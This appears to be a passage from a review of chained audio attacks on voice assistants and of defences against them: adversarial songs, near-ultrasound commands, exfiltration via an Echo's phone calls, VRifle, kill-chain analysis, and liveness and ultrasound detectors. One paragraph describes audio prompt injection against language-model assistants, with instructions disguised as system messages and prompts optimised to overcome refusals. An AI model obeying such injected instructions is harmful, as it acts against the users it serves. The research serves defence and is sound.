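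The researchers did not test the reasons for this gap, but their other results narrow down the possibilities. Plain synthetic speech in the two best voices, played through the Echo's own speaker, woke the device more than 90 per cent of the time. The microphones could therefore pick up commands from the speaker, but the adversarial changes stopped working when played this way. Small differences in the sound can have this effect. When an Echo plays a song itself, the sound reaches its microphones from a few centimetres away, through the casing and off nearby objects. The Bluetooth connection also compresses the audio, which may remove some of the fine detail.

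Two further explanations concern the Echo's own processing. The Echo turns down its volume after the wake word, which would weaken the rest of a hidden command but can't explain why so few samples woke it. It may also compare what it hears with what it is playing, to ignore its own output. Amazon has patented methods for recognising self-generated wake words, but Esposito and colleagues could not confirm that the Echo Dot used them, and if it did, the methods did not stop plain speech.

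The experiment suggests that the 2018 proposal was not a practical attack with the methods of that time. An attacker could control an Echo with plain speech that everyone in the room could hear, but hidden commands almost always failed. Esposito and colleagues considered them too unreliable for a real attack. They found one modest use for them, keeping Mask Attack open, which only required the Echo to recognise its wake word.

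### Sending data out through an assistant

*Using Inaudible Audio and Voice Assistants to Transmit Sensitive Data over Telephony* (2020) describes a sequential attack that uses the assistant to send out stolen data rather than as the target. Malware on a laptop has found a password or a bank account number, but the network would block or detect an attempt to send it over the internet. The malware therefore commands a nearby Echo to phone the attacker, then plays the data aloud so that the call transmits it.

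The researchers encoded the data as pairs of tones, as a telephone keypad does with digits, and shifted them to near-ultrasound so that people would barely hear them. Distortion in the Echo's microphones brought the tones back to normal frequencies. A phone call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz, so the call passed on the recovered tones and removed sounds outside that range.

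The researchers tested this with a MacBook Pro and an Echo Plus, and recorded the call at the other end. The connection carried only about 60 bits a second, half of them used to correct errors. A five-minute call could therefore transmit 9,000 bits of data, or a little over a kilobyte, which is ample for passwords and encryption keys but far too little to copy a hard drive. In quiet conditions, more than 89 per cent of the bits arrived correctly even when the Echo was 100 inches (2.5 metres) away, except at the highest and least audible frequency they tried. Background noise near the Echo caused more errors.

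The experiment tested only the last part of the attack. The researchers assume that the laptop is already infected, and they rely on earlier work to show that malware could hide the command that places the call. They judged that people would not notice the tones from their own impression of the sound, without running a listening test. The transfer also depends on the Echo being able to call any number. The researchers note that if calls were restricted to the owner's contacts, the attacker would have to find another way in.

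VoicEmployer had already used a phone call to let an app without internet permission send out information, but the app could send only what the assistant said aloud. The laptop malware can send any file it can read, through a device that it has not infected and that the laptop's security software does not monitor.

CapSpeaker, which Ji and colleagues published in 2021, doesn't need a loudspeaker. Malware varies the voltage across the capacitors in an electronic device, such as a lamp, so that they vibrate and emit an ultrasonic command. Malware could therefore use more kinds of device to attack an assistant, but the infected device must be very close to the target. Xia and colleagues list the range as 10.5 cm.

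### VRifle: adversarial audio on an ultrasonic carrier

VRifle, the layered attack by Li and colleagues, combines adversarial audio with ultrasonic delivery. A plain ultrasonic command fails when the user is talking, as their tests showed. Adversarial audio can change how a recogniser transcribes someone's speech, but the user is likely to notice an odd noise. VRifle sends the adversarial audio by ultrasound while the user speaks, so the user hears nothing unusual and the recogniser transcribes the attacker's command instead of the user's.

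The timing also disguises the assistant's response, because people expect the device to light up and answer when they have just spoken to it. Li and colleagues suggest that an attacker could record the user's request and replay it by ultrasound afterwards, so the user also gets what they asked for.

Their optimisation resembles the earlier ones. It minimises the average loss

E[L(f(x + u(δ)), y)]

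where x is whatever the user happens to say, y is the attacker's command, and u describes how the ultrasonic carrier and the microphone change the adversarial signal δ. The average covers many spoken requests, positions and small errors in timing. There is no penalty on the size of δ, because nobody hears it, so the attacker can make it as strong as the recording allows.

That freedom made the attack much more effective in simulations. Li and colleagues tested a single signal on 29,150 recordings of requests that they had not used to create it. When they limited its strength to a fifth of the maximum, it made the recogniser output "open the door" for 649 of them (2 per cent). Without the limit, it did so for 18,946 (65 per cent). A second signal, designed to make the recogniser output nothing, worked on 94 per cent. VRifle plays the two in succession, so that the first replaces the start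 of the user's request and the second suppresses the rest, including any attempt to cancel the command.

The difficulty was the distortion u, which varies with the microphone's position and which the usual methods of simulating a room do not capture. Li and colleagues measured it by sending test tones from different angles to the kind of phone they meant to attack. When they ignored the distortion in the optimisation, none of 120 attempts worked. A rough approximation gave 26 successes, and the full model gave 120. Layering the two techniques therefore worked only because the researchers designed the adversarial audio for its carrier. Esposito and colleagues, by contrast, took songs made for ordinary playback and sent them through a path that Devil's Whisper was not designed for.

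### How far VRifle's results extend

With a specialised transmitter, VRifle succeeded in every trial at distances of 1 to 9 metres and in 88.7 per cent of trials at 10 metres. Performance declined beyond that. A portable version worked every time up to 1.5 metres, and an ordinary high-end loudspeaker had an effective range of about 20 cm. To work reliably, the signal also had to be louder than the user's voice. It worked somewhat more than half the time at equal loudness and about 95 per cent of the time when it was 5 decibels louder.

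These ranges come from tests on DeepSpeech2, a published recogniser, not on a commercial assistant. Li and colleagues recorded the mixture of speech and ultrasound on phones, then passed the recordings to DeepSpeech2, whose internal details they had used to create the attack. They acknowledge that the method is much less general without those details, and that nobody had yet produced a comparable attack on an undisclosed recogniser. The attacker also needs a device like the victim's to measure the distortion. A signal designed for a Xiaomi phone worked 94 per cent of the time on a Google Pixel, but 32 per cent on an iPhone 14 Pro.

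Li and colleagues tested VRifle against six defences. Five process the sound before recognition to try to destroy adversarial changes while leaving speech intact. The table gives the share of requests that VRifle changed to "open the door", first for an attacker who did not expect the defence and then for one who took it into account. The last column gives the share of characters that the recogniser got wrong when there was no attack, which shows how the defence affects ordinary users.

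| Defence | Unprepared attacker | Prepared attacker | Errors in ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | – | 11% |
| Storing each measurement less precisely | 98% | – | 13% |
| Removing quiet passages | 99% | – | 24% |
| Compressing the audio | 96% | – | 12% |
| Keeping only a narrow band of frequencies | 12% | 79% | 41% |
| Greatly reducing the sampling rate | 19% | 81% | 35% |

The first three defences barely affected the attack. The other two worked against an unprepared attacker, but only at settings that made the recogniser nearly useless for everyone else. Milder settings did less harm to ordinary requests but let more attacks through.

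The sixth defence was a detector that Roy, Shen and colleagues published with their long-range ultrasonic attack. It looks for traces that ultrasonic speech leaves in a recording. It identified 45 per cent of VRifle's signals, and 31 per cent when the attacker had prepared for the detector. Li and colleagues explain that VRifle's signal lacks the normal structure of speech, and so lacks some of the features the detector relies on.

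The same layering can protect an assistant. *SUAD* puts adversarial audio on an ultrasonic carrier to disrupt attackers' ultrasonic commands. In tests on six phones, it blocked more than 98 per cent of them.

### Combinations aimed at audio language models

*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends layered attacks to systems built on language models. It used near-ultrasound from ordinary speakers to deliver prompts optimised to overcome a model's refusals, and reports that this worked on commercial systems without knowledge of their internals.

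In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study a situation more like VRifle's, in which a user is talking to an assistant that can use tools and an attacker adds an instruction to the same audio. They tried ten ways of disguising the instruction. Some use ultrasonic carriers, some distort the instruction until it resembles background noise, and others leave it audible but in a foreign language or a dialect. As a second layer, the instruction begins with a phrase that imitates a system message, such as an announcement that the task has changed, to make the model give it priority over the user's request.

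Chen and colleagues optimised AudioHijack's sounds with full knowledge of a model's internals, just as VRifle's were optimised with full knowledge of its speech recogniser. Liu and colleagues instead applied fixed transformations to synthetic speech, which requires no access to the model, and tested the results on 11 models. Their attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 69 per cent of the time on average.

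The result is surprising because Li and colleagues found that a user's voice drowned out plain ultrasonic commands, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different signals and levels of loudness. A possible explanation is that an ordinary recogniser tries to produce one transcript from all the audio it receives, while an audio language model can follow two overlapping voices and select which to act on. If so, a model that works better in noisy rooms would also be easier to attack this way.

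Most of the evidence comes from a simulated environment, where the researchers recorded which tools each model tried to use. They warn that an attempt there does not prove that a deployed assistant would complete the action. They also tested selected attacks with volunteers on a commercial phone built around the Doubao assistant, and report that the attacks were effective and hard to notice. They advise treating the physical results as evidence about the devices and surroundings they tested.

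### Evidence of use outside laboratories

Researchers carried out every attack documented in these studies. The Alexa versus Alexa trial took place in volunteers' homes, using the researchers' own Echo. Xia and colleagues also attacked only their own devices.

NUIT has an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, CVE-2023-33248, with a severity score of 7.6 out of 10. McKee and Noever describe it as an unpatched flaw that could spread through popular video sites and affect billions of devices. The entry records that Alexa devices accept near-ultrasound commands, but it does not report that criminals have sent any. The figure of billions is an estimate of how many voice assistants exist, and Xia and colleagues found that vulnerability varies greatly between models.

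One way to deliver these attacks is through a malicious skill that imitates the name of a genuine one, so that an owner who asks for the real skill opens the wrong one. This would be a convenient way to get a malicious radio station onto an Echo. According to Esposito and colleagues, a 2021 study by Lentzsch and colleagues examined more than 90,000 skills and found no systematic use of this trick. However, the study checked for deceptive names, not for commands hidden in the audio that skills played, and it did not cover apps, videos or Bluetooth connections.

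## Are chained attacks harder to detect?

The argument that chained attacks are harder to detect has three premises:

1. Each detector watches one stage of the attack.
2. In a chain, each stage can look harmless by itself. An app plays a sound, the owner hears nothing odd, the speech recogniser receives a clear command, and a trusted assistant carries it out.
3. No component compares the stages.

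If all three are true, the chain passes unnoticed. Four kinds of detector might still catch it: the owner, a malware scanner, an audio detector (software that checks recordings for signs of manipulation or of a loudspeaker) and an activity log. The log here includes any lasting record of what the assistant did, such as a call list or an email confirming a purchase.

### What each detector can see

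Most detectors watch one stage of an attack. A malware scanner examines apps, an audio detector examines a recording, and an activity log shows the outcome. Gong and Poellabauer surveyed defences in 2018 and found that each addressed one category of attack and assumed that the defender knew how that attack worked. One defence, AuDroid, controls how apps use a phone's audio channels. Gong and Poellabauer conclude that it can stop self-issued commands but not ultrasonic commands or adversarial audio from another device. For those, it relies on recognising the owner's voice, which they consider too weak.

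Researchers also tend to study the stages separately. *Sok* (2024), a survey of security in voice-controlled systems, assumes that the assistant runs on a trusted platform. This simplifies the study of attacks that use sound, but it rules out attacks through the operating system and every chain that begins with malware on the device. The experiments with malware have the opposite gap, as the table shows.

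| Attack | Owner | Malware scanner | Audio detector | Activity log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVS-Attack | Sound levels only, no listeners | Five apps, no alarms | No test | No test |
| RocketGo | Noticed 64 of 140 attempts at random moments | Dozens of engines, no alarms | No test | No test |
| Alexa versus Alexa | Everyone in the same room heard the commands | No malware to scan | No separate test | No test |

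Li and colleagues tested an audio detector on VRifle, and it caught fewer than half of the signals, but VRifle involved no malware. None of these experiments tested a single attack against all four detectors.

The first premise doesn't hold for the owner, who can observe several stages. Someone in the room may hear the command and the reply, see a light come on, and later find a purchase they didn't make.

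### How harmless each stage looks

The app has the best record of any stage for looking harmless, since no scanner flagged VoicEmployer or RocketGo. *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (Esposito, 2023) explains that antivirus software has difficulty recognising such attacks because programs ordinarily play audio, and only the spoken command inside the recording is malicious. Attackers can generate that command in many synthetic voices, so a scanner can't rely on finding a known file.

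But a chain may also need stages that look less innocent. RocketGo recorded the owner's phone calls to obtain the wake phrase, which would be suspicious in a game even if it never spoke to an assistant. The scanners missed that too, so their failure to flag the game can't be attributed only to the assistant hiding the harmful acts.

The owner is harder to fool. Zhang, Wen and colleagues measured how loudly a phone had to play the wake phrase to activate its own assistant. In 30 decibels of background noise, the phrase had to reach 44 decibels, so it stood out clearly. In 68 decibels of noise, 67 was enough. This fits their trial, in which volunteers noticed every attempt on a quiet road and none in a restaurant. In a more varied setting, which the paper calls "walking in specific places", they noticed 24 of 40 attempts.

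Most listeners still noticed noise in the songs altered by Devil's Whisper, which weakens the argument that disguising the command makes chained attacks harder to detect. Near-ultrasound commands are harder to notice, but they work on fewer devices.

The recogniser receives a clear command if the attacker uses plain speech or a well-recovered ultrasonic signal, but in adversarial audio the sound and the transcript don't match. A detector could look for that mismatch, although VRifle's results show that a detector designed for one kind of hidden command may miss another.

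NUIT came closest to making every stage look harmless, but Xia and colleagues tested it without a malicious app, so there was nothing for a malware scanner to examine. The complete sequence in the second premise therefore remains hypothetical.

Owners can also notice an attack without recognising it. Esposito and colleagues report one such case from the household trial of Alexa versus Alexa. After the Echo announced a new Bluetooth connection, one participant asked Alexa what had happened and whether it was connected to something, but its answers did not reveal the connection.

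### Whether anything compares the stages

That exchange supports the third premise. The Echo's software had a record of the connection and the participant suspected something, but nothing linked the record to the suspicion.

Diao and colleagues describe a similar gap in Android, which could not distinguish the owner's commands from those played through the phone's speaker.

This results from how companies built these systems, and they could build them differently. A phone's operating system controls both the speaker and the microphone, so it could check whether an app was playing speech when the assistant heard a command. An Echo already links the two to some extent, because it lowers its volume when it hears the wake word. AuDroid was an early attempt to make this check on a phone.

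The case that chained attacks are harder to detect is stronger when the chain crosses between devices. If a laptop plays a near-ultrasound command to a phone, the laptop has a record of the playback and the phone has a record of the command. Different companies may have made the two devices, and neither can ordinarily access the other's records. The attack that sends stolen files through an Echo's phone call has the same advantage.

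Security analysts in other fields already try to close such gaps. MITRE (2012), an American non-profit that does research for the government, recommends analysing evidence from every stage of an attack and correlating the results to find telltale signs.

### The kill-chain reply

MITRE's advice draws on a model that leads to the opposite conclusion about chains. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called a kill chain:

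1. Researching the target
2. Preparing the malicious file
3. Delivering it
4. Exploiting a weakness to run it
5. Installing a way back in
6. Establishing remote control
7. Acting on the intruder's objectives

On one view, each extra stage in a chained attack gives the defender another chance to stop it, because the intruder must complete every stage.

Hutchins and colleagues at the defence company Lockheed Martin match each stage with possible defences. A vigilant user may notice the delivery, antivirus software may disrupt the installation, and an audit log may reveal the final actions. A chained attack on a voice assistant would have to get past much the same detectors.

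Their main example comes from March 2009, when the company received three malicious emails within three weeks. The first two carried PDF files that exploited a known flaw. The third looked different, with a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file supposedly about celebrities without makeup. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft didn't yet know about, so no patch existed.

The company's analysts blocked it anyway. The attackers had changed the most sophisticated part of the attack but reused other parts, including the backdoor, the encryption method and an internet address from the second email. The analysts had learned to look for these after the earlier attempts.

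A similar approach could work against voice attacks. An attacker might invent a new way of hiding a command but still use the same app, the same server or the same phone number to receive the calls. A household would probably see the attack only once, but an app store, a phone company or the assistant's maker could compare many cases.

Esposito's version of the kill chain for self-issued commands has six steps: researching the target, preparing the audio, gaining a foothold from which to play it, making the device execute the commands, keeping access, and achieving the attacker's aims. *The VOCODES Kill Chain for Voice Controllable Devices* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2024) uses this version to describe the Alexa versus Alexa attack from start to finish.

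Counting the steps in the kill chain overstates the number of chances to catch an attack. The attacker can research and prepare the attack on a smart speaker bought online, so the victim can't detect this work. Esposito also notes that attackers may skip some steps and repeat others. An attacker who wants to unlock a door once, for example, doesn't need lasting access.

In the intrusions that Hutchins and colleagues studied, analysts had time to examine files and update their defences. A voice assistant can act within seconds of hearing its wake word, so only an automatic check could stop it at that point. Defenders have more time to detect the attack earlier, while a malicious app is waiting on the phone, or after an attacker has paired a device with the Echo but not yet used it.

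An alert also doesn't stop an attack if nobody acts on it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) examines how thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer. According to press reports it cites, Target's security software issued an urgent alert each time the thieves installed the malware that moved the data out. Its antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server. The security team did not act on the alerts, and Target's officials said they were unaware of the breach until the Justice Department contacted the company about two weeks later.

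### Adding a stage or replacing one

The kill-chain reply applies most clearly when an attacker adds a stage and leaves the rest of the attack unchanged. But many combinations replace one source of evidence with another. DolphinAttack needed a transmitter near the victim, which somebody might see. A malicious app removes the need for a transmitter, but a scanner might find the app. Adversarial audio makes a spoken command harder for people to understand, but it adds distortions that an audio detector might recognise.

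Whether such a change helps the attacker depends on how likely the attack was to be noticed before. Let *a* be the chance that the owner notices a plain spoken command, *b* the chance that they notice a disguised one, and *d* the chance that an audio detector catches the disguise. If the owner and the detector fail independently, the disguise makes the attack harder to detect only when

(1 − b)(1 − d) > 1 − a

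Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner who is awake would notice 80 per cent of plain commands and 20 per cent of disguised ones, and that the detector catches 30 per cent of disguised commands. A disguised command escapes both with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so disguising the command lowers the chance of detection from 80 to 44 per cent.

Now suppose the owner is asleep and would notice even the plain command only 30 per cent of the time. If the other numbers stay the same, disguising the command raises the chance of detection from 30 to 44 per cent, because the attacker has added evidence in order to hide a sound the owner would probably have missed. A chain is therefore harder to detect when it defeats the detector that was most likely to catch the attack.

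### The evidence that a chain adds

A chained attack can also leave evidence that a person speaking to the assistant would not. The most direct example is audio that plays during a command. In GVS-Attack, an app opened the assistant and then played speech, which few ordinary apps would have reason to do. Playback alone is weaker evidence, because people often talk to a smart speaker while it is playing music. Diao and colleagues suggest that the assistant could suspend any app using the speaker, but acknowledge that this might silence a message notification.

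Repetition can also be a sign of an attack. Esposito and colleagues found that an Echo stopped recognising commands in certain synthetic voices if they played the commands too many times in a short period. They suspect this is a defence against replayed recordings, since a person never says a phrase exactly the same way twice. The commands worked again after a few minutes, or after the researchers moved the device.

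The assistant often replies aloud during an attack. VoicEmployer had to confirm each call aloud, so an owner nearby could hear a short conversation. In Esposito and colleagues' tests, the Echo always asked for confirmation before making calls or purchases, and sometimes before controlling devices or changing the calendar. A failed attempt may also be audible, because Google's assistant responded to some requests on a locked phone by telling the owner to unlock it.

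An attacker can hide some of this evidence, but doing so may leave other traces. NUIT, for example, turned Siri's voice down. Unless the attacker turns it up again, the owner may notice the next time they ask Siri a question.

Indicator lights are silent and easy to miss or misunderstand. An Echo's light turns green during a call, which could reveal that somebody is using the device to listen to the room. When Esposito and colleagues surveyed 18 Echo owners, only 27 per cent knew what the green light meant. The light may also be out of sight, and on the fourth-generation model it is at the bottom of the device.

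The assistant's activity log remains after its lights and sounds stop. Amazon also emails the account holder after a purchase, so the owner can cancel an order they didn't place. A changed calendar entry, a sent message or a premium-rate call leaves a record too. These records can limit the damage from a purchase, but they come too late to stop a burglar from using an unlocked door. A log may also mislead the owner, because it can show that the assistant carried out a request without identifying who made it. Neither Esposito and colleagues nor Zhang, Wen and colleagues report asking participants to check such records, so their experiments don't measure how often owners would notice them.

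### False alarms: an invented example

Combining detectors can catch more attacks, but it also affects how many false alarms they produce. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose three checks each catch 30 per cent of attacks, and whether one check misses an attack has no bearing on the others. An attack escapes all three with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Together, the checks therefore catch

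1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

This is the kill-chain reply in its most favourable form. Three mediocre checks catch more than twice as many attacks as one.

The result depends on the checks failing independently. If all three miss the same kind of attack, combining them won't catch it. RocketGo's VirusTotal results illustrate this risk, as the app passed all of the roughly 60 antivirus engines listed by Zhang, Wen and colleagues. If each engine had had an independent 30 per cent chance of flagging it, the chance of all 60 missing it would have been 0.7⁶⁰, or about one in two billion. The engines must have had a much lower chance than that, or tended to miss the same things, or both, so adding another similar engine would have achieved little.

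Now suppose that each check also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of genuine commands, and that one command in a million is an attack. If an alarm from any one check is enough, the proportion of genuine commands that cause a false alarm is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent

A million commands would produce about 29,700 false alarms and, on average, 0.66 true ones, or roughly 45,000 false alarms for each true one. A household that gives 20 commands a day would have about four false alarms a week and could expect an attack once every 137 years.

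Requiring more than one check to fire reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms per million commands | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one check fires | 66% | 29,700 | 45,000 |
| At least two fire | 22% | 298 | 1,400 |
| All three fire | 2.7% | 1 | 37 |

With the strictest rule, about one alarm in 38 is true, but more than 97 per cent of attacks go undetected. An individual owner would gain almost nothing from this rule, though it might still be useful to a company that handles a billion commands a day. Each day the company would receive about 1,000 false alarms and 27 true ones, few enough for staff to investigate, and it could use what they learned to look for the other 973 attacks.

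Axelsson (1999) identified this problem in computer security generally in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the proportion of attacks caught, limits how well an intrusion detector performs. Axelsson (2000) illustrates the principle with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having the disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

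The same calculation shows how much a system could gain by comparing the stages. In the invented example, each check is 30 times as likely to fire during an attack as during a genuine command, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. Three independent alarms multiply them by 30³, or 27,000. If the odds start at one in a million, they rise to 0.027 to 1, so about one such case in 38 is a real attack, as in the table.

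Suppose the system also checks whether the device was playing sound, which it is during every attack but only 5 per cent of genuine commands. This would multiply the odds that an alarm is true by another 20, to 0.54 to 1, so about one alarm in three would be true. The system would still catch as many attacks as before, because the device plays sound in all of them. In this example, chaining would make the attacks easier to identify by providing the extra evidence.

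These figures assume that false alarms are independent too, which may be unrealistic. Esposito points out that disabled people often use synthetic voices to control their devices. A command spoken this way might trigger several checks at once, because it is synthetic, comes from a loudspeaker and coincides with playback. If this happened with one command in 1,000, the strictest rule would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million commands instead of one. There would be about 37,000 false alarms for each true one, and most would affect these users.

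### Harder to detect or more likely to succeed?

An attack can be hard to detect and still be a poor way to control an assistant. In RocketGo's first trial, 67 of the 140 attempts succeeded, volunteers noticed another 64, and the remaining nine failed without anyone noticing. Those nine would count as successes if only stealth were measured, but the attacker would have gained nothing from them.

The chance of success falls as an attacker adds stages, in the same way that the chance of escaping detection does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an app has a 90 per cent chance of playing its sound at the right time, the sound has an 80 per cent chance of waking the assistant, and the assistant then has a 50 per cent chance of understanding the command. The attack succeeds with probability

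0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36

If the attack must also escape the three independent checks from the previous example, and escaping them doesn't affect whether the command works, its chance of succeeding undetected is 0.36 × 0.343, or about 12 per cent.

In a real attack, one stage's success may depend on how well it suits the next, as it did for VRifle. An attack that works well on one device could also fail on many of the others it reaches. Esposito warns that audio prepared for one Echo model won't necessarily work on another, because the speakers and microphones are arranged differently.

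An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again. With a 36 per cent chance each time, three independent attempts have a 74 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if the owner has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, the chance that they notice at least one rises to 49 per cent. Repeated malware scans may not raise the chance of detection in the same way, since an app that passed the first scan will probably pass an identical one.

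## Defences that examine the sound

Several teams have built defences that check the sound for signs that a loudspeaker produced the command, for traces of ultrasound, or for changes that mislead a speech recogniser. Most stop well over 90 per cent of the attacks in their developers' main tests, but they do worse with unfamiliar equipment or against an attacker who knows how they work.

### Did a live person speak?

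Gong and Poellabauer first checked whether the assistants of 2018 rejected recordings. They played a synthetic female voice through headphones, half a metre from an Amazon Echo Dot and a Google Home Mini. The user of both devices was a man. Alexa ordered a $350 laptop. Google Home did not allow purchases above $100, but it ordered $15 worth of paper towels. The researchers then turned on the feature that learns a user's voice. Alexa still placed the order. Google Home refused the synthetic voice but accepted a recording of the user.

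One proposed defence is liveness detection, which uses only the recording to judge whether a command came from a live person or a loudspeaker. A loudspeaker spreads sound in a different pattern from a mouth, and playback usually weakens the low frequencies. Earlier detectors, designed to protect voice logins, could also use the pop of a person's breath, but that fades within a short distance. A detector for smart speakers has to work at much greater distances, since an Echo Dot responded to commands from a loudspeaker 28.9 metres away along a corridor.

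To test the idea, Gong and Poellabauer collected 296 recordings of the word "Alexa" from 22 positions in and around one meeting room. A person spoke 100 of them, and a loudspeaker, an iPod and a pair of headphones played the rest. A classifier used 222 features of each recording to separate the live voice from the playback. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.90 on live speech and 0.94 on playback. That is roughly 22 mistakes in the 296 recordings. Gong and Poellabauer acknowledge that three playback devices in a fixed setting are too few to show how well the method generalises. They tested only plain replay, with no attempt at evasion.

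In *Void*, Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues (2020) tried a similar approach on a much larger scale. They collected 10,209 commands from 120 people and replayed them through 15 speakers to produce 244,964 attack recordings. Void relies mainly on how a sound's power is spread across frequencies. In one example, about 70 per cent of the power in a live voice lay below 1 kHz, while the same share from a phone's speaker was spread across frequencies up to about 4 kHz. Better loudspeakers don't show this pattern, so Void also measures low-frequency peaks, which are fewer in replayed speech.

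On these recordings, Void could be set to accept 0.3 per cent of attacks and reject the same percentage of live commands. This shared figure is called the equal error rate. It was 11.6 per cent on a public collection from a 2017 competition, which included recordings made with professional studio equipment. At that rate, a household giving 20 commands a day would have two or three refused. Adding a second simple classifier reduced the rate to 8.7 per cent. The team consulted speech engineers, who wanted a rate of about 10 per cent or less and almost no delay. Void by itself took 35 milliseconds per command.

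The gap between 0.3 and 11.6 per cent probably reflects how closely the test equipment matched the equipment used in training. In one experiment, the team trained Void on men's voices replayed through a single speaker, then tested it on women's voices replayed through two others, and it detected 82.1 per cent of those attacks. It also detected only 81.1 per cent of the replays from one studio loudspeaker in the public collection. Varied surroundings mattered less, as Void detected 96.2 per cent of about 120,000 replays recorded around an office building.

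Ahmed and colleagues also tested Void against several attacks other than plain replay.

| Attack | Recordings | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled commands that people can't understand | 1,250 | 99.7% |
| Ultrasonic commands that an Echo Dot had accepted | 311 | 100% |
| Synthetic speech through four speakers | 15,446 | 90.2% |
| Replay with background noise removed and low frequencies boosted | 350 | 89.1% |
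| Replay with a stronger bass boost | 430 | 86.3% |
| Replay while two people chatted nearby | 3,600 | 98.2% |

These figures cover attacks only, so they don't show how many live commands Void would have refused at the same setting. The two tests with altered frequencies come closest to simulating an attacker who adapts, because the team adjusted the recordings by hand to imitate the power pattern of a live voice. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could find better changes by using the classifier's own mathematics, in effect making adversarial audio against the detector.

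A second sensor can provide evidence that the microphone cannot. One earlier scheme used a phone's magnetometer to sense the magnet in a loudspeaker, but according to Gong and Poellabauer it worked only within 10 cm. Another used Wi-Fi signals to check that someone in the room was moving, but people often give commands while sitting still.

*Continuous Authentication for Voice Assistants* (Feng, Fawaz and Shin, 2017) describes VAuth, a system that uses an accelerometer in glasses, an earbud or a necklace to measure the vibrations that speech sends through the wearer's body. VAuth compares these vibrations with the microphone's recording piece by piece, discards the pieces that don't match, and lets the command through only if the remainder matches. An attacker would have to shake the sensor as well as reach the microphone. Even a 90-decibel sound aimed at the sensor from more than 30 cm away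 had no measurable effect.

Eighteen people spoke 30 commands with the sensor in each position, first standing still and then jogging. While they stood still, VAuth matched more than 97 per cent of commands to the right vibrations and wrongly matched 0.09 per cent of non-matching pairs. Two people who spoke quietly had more trouble with the necklace.

A long command is less likely to match by accident. Suppose that the speech sounds in two unrelated signals have an average similarity of μ, and that VAuth requires an average above a threshold h. For a command with n speech sounds, the chance of a false match is at most

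exp(−2n(h − μ)²)

If h exceeds μ by 0.3 (an invented figure), this limit is about 17 per cent for 10 sounds and 0.5 per cent for 30. The formula treats the sounds as independent, so an attacker who chose words resembling what the user was saying at that moment could do better than it suggests.

A drawback of VAuth is that the user has to wear a sensor, and relatives without one could not use the assistant. In a survey of 952 people, 70 per cent said they would wear at least one version of VAuth, but the researchers had just described the attacks to them. Before hearing about them, 86 per cent had thought voice assistants were secure.

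### Did ultrasound carry the command?

Some detectors look for m(t)², the square of the speech signal, which is a by-product of recovering speech from ultrasound. Those published with DolphinAttack and SurfingAttack check for its effects between 500 and 1,000 Hz. The detector by Roy, Shen and colleagues also checks for energy below 50 Hz. It missed more than half of VRifle's signals.

Xia and colleagues explain why their own attack, NUIT, leaves weaker traces. NUIT transmits only one of the two copies of the speech that ordinary amplitude modulation produces, and its by-product is proportional to

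m(t)² + m̂(t)²

where m̂(t) is the speech with every frequency component shifted by a quarter of a cycle. If the speech is a single 1 kHz tone, the two terms are a squared cosine and a squared sine, which always add up to one. The 2 kHz tone that would have revealed an ordinary ultrasonic attack disappears. Real speech contains many frequencies, so some by-product remains.

The team's recordings of "Hey Siri" show both traces in an ordinary ultrasonic attack and neither in NUIT. The formula explains the missing high-frequency trace better than the missing low-frequency one, because the sum still rises and falls with the loudness of the speech. Xia and colleagues compared pictures of the sound but did not run the earlier detectors on NUIT, so their work does not show how often those detectors would miss it.

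They propose a detector that uses the near-ultrasound itself. A NUIT command lies between 16 and 22 kHz, which is low enough for some of it to remain in the digital recording beside the speech it produced. The detector splits the recording at 16 kHz, squares the upper part as the microphone's distortion does, and measures how closely the result follows the lower part:

R = (1/T) ∫ s_b(t) s_p(t)² dt

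Here s_b is the part below 16 kHz, s_p is the part above it, and T is the length of the window the detector examines, 40 milliseconds. If R is above 0.55 or below −0.55, the detector reports an attack. A live voice should give an R much closer to zero, because its words don't come from the near-ultrasound.

Xia and colleagues tried this on 300 recordings of the wake phrase for an iPhone XR. A person spoke 100 of them, the iPhone's own speaker played 100 as NUIT attacks, and a Samsung phone 5 cm away played the other 100. The detector made no mistakes, but this was a simulation on saved recordings because the team could not modify a commercial assistant. A hundred recordings of a person's voice are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly rejected 3 per cent of spoken commands would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on 100 of them.

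They argue that an attacker can't avoid the match, since the same near-ultrasound has to produce the command, but they did not test whether an attacker could. The method also works only against near-ultrasound attacks. A recording made at 44,100 measurements a second can't represent a 25 kHz carrier, so a DolphinAttack command would leave nothing in the upper part to compare.

Using several microphones avoids this problem, because ultrasound and speech travel around a device differently. At 500 Hz, sound has a wavelength of about 70 cm and bends around a smart speaker, so microphones on every side pick it up about equally. At 25 kHz, the wavelength is about 1.4 cm, and the speaker blocks much of the sound from microphones on the far side. The difference in level between microphones remains after distortion has turned the ultrasound into speech.

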